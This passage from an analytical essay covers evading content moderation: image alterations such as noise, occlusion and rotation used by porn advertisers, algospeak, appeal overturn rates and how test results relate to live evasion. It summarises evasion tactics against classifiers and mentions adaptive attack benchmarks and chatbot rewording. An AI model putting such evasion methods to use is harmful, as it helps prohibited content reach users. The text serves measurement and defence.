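The Malèna software first kept only the images with text or a QR code, because an advertisement needs contact details. It then examined each person in those images separately. This works because an advertiser can't obscure the whole picture without losing the customer's interest. Malèna found 4,353 altered advertisements, about 0.1% of the images.

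The researchers ran these advertisements through four detectors, from Google, Baidu, Yahoo and Clarifai. Each detector caught between 28% and 40% of them, and 35.6% got past all four.

These rates make the detectors look worse than they were, because Yuan and colleagues counted an image only if it got past at least one of the four. If there were another 4,353 altered advertisements that every detector caught, Yahoo's rate would be 70% instead of 40%. The collection also left out anything the platforms had already removed. Nobody knows how many altered images the advertisers tried to post, so we can't calculate an attack success rate for either platform from this collection.

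What the study does establish is which alterations people used. The shares add up to more than 100% because many images combined several.

| Alteration | Share of the 4,353 images |
|---|---|
| Added noise | 48.9% |
| Covering part of the picture | 34.8% |
| Rotation | 24.9% |
| Blur | 19.0% |
| Changed colours | 3.7% |
| Added texture | 3.0% |
| Transparency and overlays | 1.0% |

Laboratory tests don't always include the alterations these advertisers used. Alecci and colleagues tested commercial services with seven edits, including noise and blur. Three of the seven changed colours, which fewer than 4% of these advertisers did, and none covered part of an image or rotated it.

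Yuan and colleagues also searched for images that got past all four detectors and had barely visible changes, like those in research on adversarial examples, but found none. To check that Malèna wasn't missing such images, they made 200 that fooled Yahoo's detector. Malèna caught 196 of them.

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) makes the same point about machine-learning security in general. The team, which included researchers from Meta and two security companies, contrasts the powerful algorithms in research papers with the simple tactics that real attackers seem to use. The paper's evidence includes the cropped, masked and blurred phishing pages mentioned earlier.

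This evidence has two weaknesses. Researchers can study only the evasions they recognise, so they may miss subtle ones, although the check with 200 images makes this less of a worry for *Stealthy Porn*. Both studies also predate the wide use of language models. Asking a chatbot to reword a post is as easy as blurring a picture, and it is a much stronger attack.

### Algospeak

People also change their vocabulary to avoid moderation. This is called algospeak, and a familiar example is "unalive" for "kill" or "die". Algospeak differs from a private code because many people use and understand it.

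The advertisers on Tieba and Weibo did something similar in the text on their images. Yuan and colleagues found more than 200 images in which the advertisers had replaced sensitive words, often the names of messaging apps. For example, they wrote "penguin" for QQ, an app whose icon is a penguin. QQ users can easily work this out, but software that searches for the app's name will miss it.

It is hard to measure how much evasion relies on algospeak. Suppose a researcher finds 1,000 posts with "unalive", and 950 of them are about grief, video games or suicide prevention and break no rule. Counting all 1,000 as evasion would overstate it twentyfold. The search would also miss posts that use a newer word instead. Even for the 50 posts that do break a rule, the count doesn't show whether moderation would have caught the plain wording.

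As with other codes, widespread use makes a word easier to moderate. People may keep using it as slang long after it no longer evades any classifier.

### What removal counts leave out

Platforms often respond to criticism by publishing how much content they have removed. Between November 2025 and January 2026, Meta removed more than 344,000 advertisements for "nudify" apps, which use AI to make fake nude images of real people. It also removed more than 159 million scam advertisements in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them.

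Those numbers don't include the scams Meta missed. A higher count the following year could mean that Meta got better at finding scams or that scammers posted more of them.

Facebook couldn't quickly remove the video of the 2019 Christchurch shooting, according to The Next Web's *Facebook wants you to believe its AI is working against hate speech* (2021). Any count of the altered copies Facebook blocked would leave out the ones it never found.

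User reports are another possible measure. In December 2025, Meta spokesperson Andy Stone said that user reports of scam advertisements had fallen by more than half in 15 months (Fortune, 2025). This is encouraging because the reports come from people who saw the advertisements. But at Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues found that prevalence correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports. A person who believes a scam has no reason to report it, so more convincing scams could reduce reports.

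Some prohibited content gets through without evading detection. According to the OECD's *Meta's AI Ad Systems Enable Widespread Scam and Illegal Ads* (2025), scam and illegal advertisements generated up to 10% of Meta's annual revenue. Meta's systems had already flagged many of the advertisers, but with less than the 95% certainty needed for a ban.

### The Appeals Centre's 70%

Outsiders can also check individual decisions. Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body certified under the EU's Digital Services Act, hears disputes about moderation. Its transparency report (*Transparenzbericht*) for April 2025 to March 2026 covers 1,433 cases in which it reviewed a post that a platform had left up after someone reported it as hate speech. The Centre disagreed with the platform in 1,006 of them, or 70%.

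| Platform | Reviewed | Overturned |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 291 | 83% |
| Instagram | 565 | 74% |
| Facebook | 385 | 61% |
| YouTube | 192 | 58% |

The 70% does not mean that platforms get 70% of such decisions wrong. Someone has to choose to file a dispute, and people are more likely to do so when the post seems a clear violation. Suppose only 5% of the reported posts that platforms leave up really break the rules. If people are 44 times as likely to dispute one of those as a permitted post, 70% of the disputed posts will be violations:

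(0.05 × 44) ÷ (0.05 × 44 + 0.95 × 1) ≈ 0.70

A ratio of 44 is plausible because many of the disputes came from specialists. The Centre reviewed content that a platform had left up in roughly 2,100 disputes of all kinds, and three campaign groups filed more than 1,000 of them. Those groups' disputes concerned hate speech, so they probably make up most of the 1,433. The platforms' percentages can't be reliably compared either, because each group chose which posts to dispute on which platform.

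The Centre doesn't always side with complainants. When the complaint was about misinformation, it overturned only 31% of decisions to leave a post up. It also found that platforms had wrongly removed posts, overturning 35 of the 77 hate speech removals it reviewed. The 70% excludes default rulings, which the Centre makes in the user's favour when a platform doesn't supply the content. Including them would have inflated the figure without adding evidence about the posts.

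In one year, platforms left up at least 1,006 posts that users had reported and that an independent reviewer thought broke the platforms' own hate-speech rules. Platforms may dispute some of these judgments, which are not binding.

It is weaker evidence of evasion because these posts stayed up even after someone had reported them, and a disguise is supposed to work on software, not on people. In some posts, the abuse was obvious. After a football match between Liverpool and Galatasaray, an organisation filed hundreds of disputes over racist posts on Instagram, many of which compared Black players to monkeys. The Centre had reviewed 20 of them and overturned Meta's decision every time.

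The Slovak group digiQ submitted mostly Slovak-language hate speech that had either escaped automated filters or never been reviewed. The Centre overturned 84% of the decisions it reviewed for digiQ, compared with 64% and 67% for the other two groups. The gap may mean that moderation is worse in Slovak, but digiQ may also have chosen clearer cases.

### Which way the tests err

A test understates evasion if its attacks are outdated or too narrow. Yuan and colleagues found 1,430 QR codes in the altered advertisements. A common scanning program could not read 595 of them, but they still worked in WeChat, the app that customers would use. A test set without QR codes would not reveal this weakness. Tests in English can't measure failures in Slovak, and employees have told reporters that Meta's new systems miss nuance, particularly outside English. A fixed test gives its attackers no feedback,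 whereas EvoHarmBench's attacker learned to improve even on posts that had already evaded moderation on real platforms.

Other features of tests make evasion look easier than it is. Attack programs produce text that real readers wouldn't understand or bother to decode, and many of them receive an exact score after every try. *HateBench* sets no limit on queries. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* examined claims that black-box attacks fool image classifiers more than 95% of the time with fewer than 1,000 queries. It found them less effective against commercial cloud services than the research papers had suggested, and attributed the difference to several common experimental mistakes.

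Most tests also leave out enforcement against accounts. Baidu's image detector caught only 35.5% of the altered advertisements, but 2,748 of the 3,080 Tieba accounts that had posted them (89%) were gone by the end of August 2018. On Weibo, 399 of 472 accounts were still active. A test of the image detector alone would miss this difference between the platforms. Bans can come too late, though. On Tieba, 251 accounts posted one image a total of 4,171 times.

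Attackers can prepare for account checks too. Yuan and colleagues identified 211 of the Weibo accounts as hijacked from ordinary users, so they had a normal history. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts mass-produced in Pakistan, probably to let them age before use. With even a small share of these accounts, an attacker can make far more queries than the ten or fifty allowed in some tests.

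Meta nevertheless considers behavioural signals one of its main advantages, because they can expose an operation even when its content is convincing. It reports that AI-generated material is now nearly standard in many kinds of abuse, but it hasn't yet seen attackers make extensive use of AI agents that plan and adapt on their own. If that changes, real evasion will look more like tests with adaptive attackers and less like tests with fixed posts.

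These errors can be large enough to reverse a conclusion. Suppose a demanding test finds that 80% of altered posts pass the classifier. On the live platform, the intended readers understand only three-quarters of those, account checks stop half of the remainder, and user reports remove a third of what is left before many people see it. The share that succeeds is

0.80 × 0.75 × 0.50 × 0.67 ≈ 20%

A second, easier test finds that only 10% of altered posts pass. But one attacker in five on the live platform uses a newer method that the test lacks, and this method succeeds 60% of the time:

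0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 60% = 20%

One test reports eight times as much evasion as the other, yet the real rate is the same in both cases.

### Testing and observing the same system

The best way to learn how well tests predict evasion would be to measure the same system's robust recall before launch and its recall on disguised posts afterwards. None of the evasion tests described so far included this follow-up. EvoHarmBench's posts came from real platforms, but Jian and colleagues did not test those platforms' own moderation systems.

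*Stealthy Porn* comes closest to comparing laboratory tests with real evasion. Yuan and colleagues ran real advertisements through Google's and Yahoo's detectors. They also applied five kinds of distortion, at four settings each, to 250 unaltered pornographic images and ran the results through the same detectors. Noise sharply reduced detection of these images and was also the advertisers' favourite method. Some colour changes reduced detection too, but few advertisers used them, so people do not necessarily choose an alteration that works in the laboratory.

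The experiment can't show whether laboratory detection rates match those in the field. It applied one distortion at a time, while 816 of the real advertisements combined at least three distortions. The study also included only advertisements that had gotten past at least one detector, but it didn't select the laboratory images this way.

Malèna also had a much higher false-positive rate in the study's test than on real platforms, although the study was not designed to compare the two. The test set held 250 altered advertisements and 250 harmless images, and Malèna wrongly flagged 21 of the harmless ones, or 8.4%. At that rate it would have wrongly flagged about 340,000 of the 4.04 million images from Tieba and Weibo, but it flagged only 4,353 in total, rightly or wrongly. The harmless images in the test set were probably much harder to classify, on the whole, than those on the platforms.

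Meta has published both test and live results for its newer AI systems, but they can't be compared directly because they use different baselines. In tests, the systems found 10% more violations than human reviewers, averaged over different kinds of content. On Facebook, the prevalence of adult nudity after Meta deployed large language models was roughly a quarter to a third lower than a few months earlier.

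Even if the comparisons matched, a platform couldn't work out from "10% more violations" how much less harmful material its users should see unless Meta also published recall, the share of violations the system catches. If recall rises by 10%, from 50% to 55%, the share of violations missed falls from 50% to 45%, a 10% reduction. If recall rises by 10%, from 80% to 88%, the share missed falls from 20% to 12%, a 40% reduction.

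A platform could compare recall in testing with recall after launch using data it already has, provided that its labellers mark which violations are disguised, both among removed posts and in its random sample. Suppose robust recall was 60% before launch. Three months later, the platform has removed 3,000 disguised posts and estimates from the sample that another 7,000 stayed up, so recall on disguised posts is 30%. The platform can then rerun the original test. If the system still catches 60% of the test posts, attackers have probably found methods that the test didn't include. If it now catches only 30%, the system itself has probably developed a fault, for example through a bad update.
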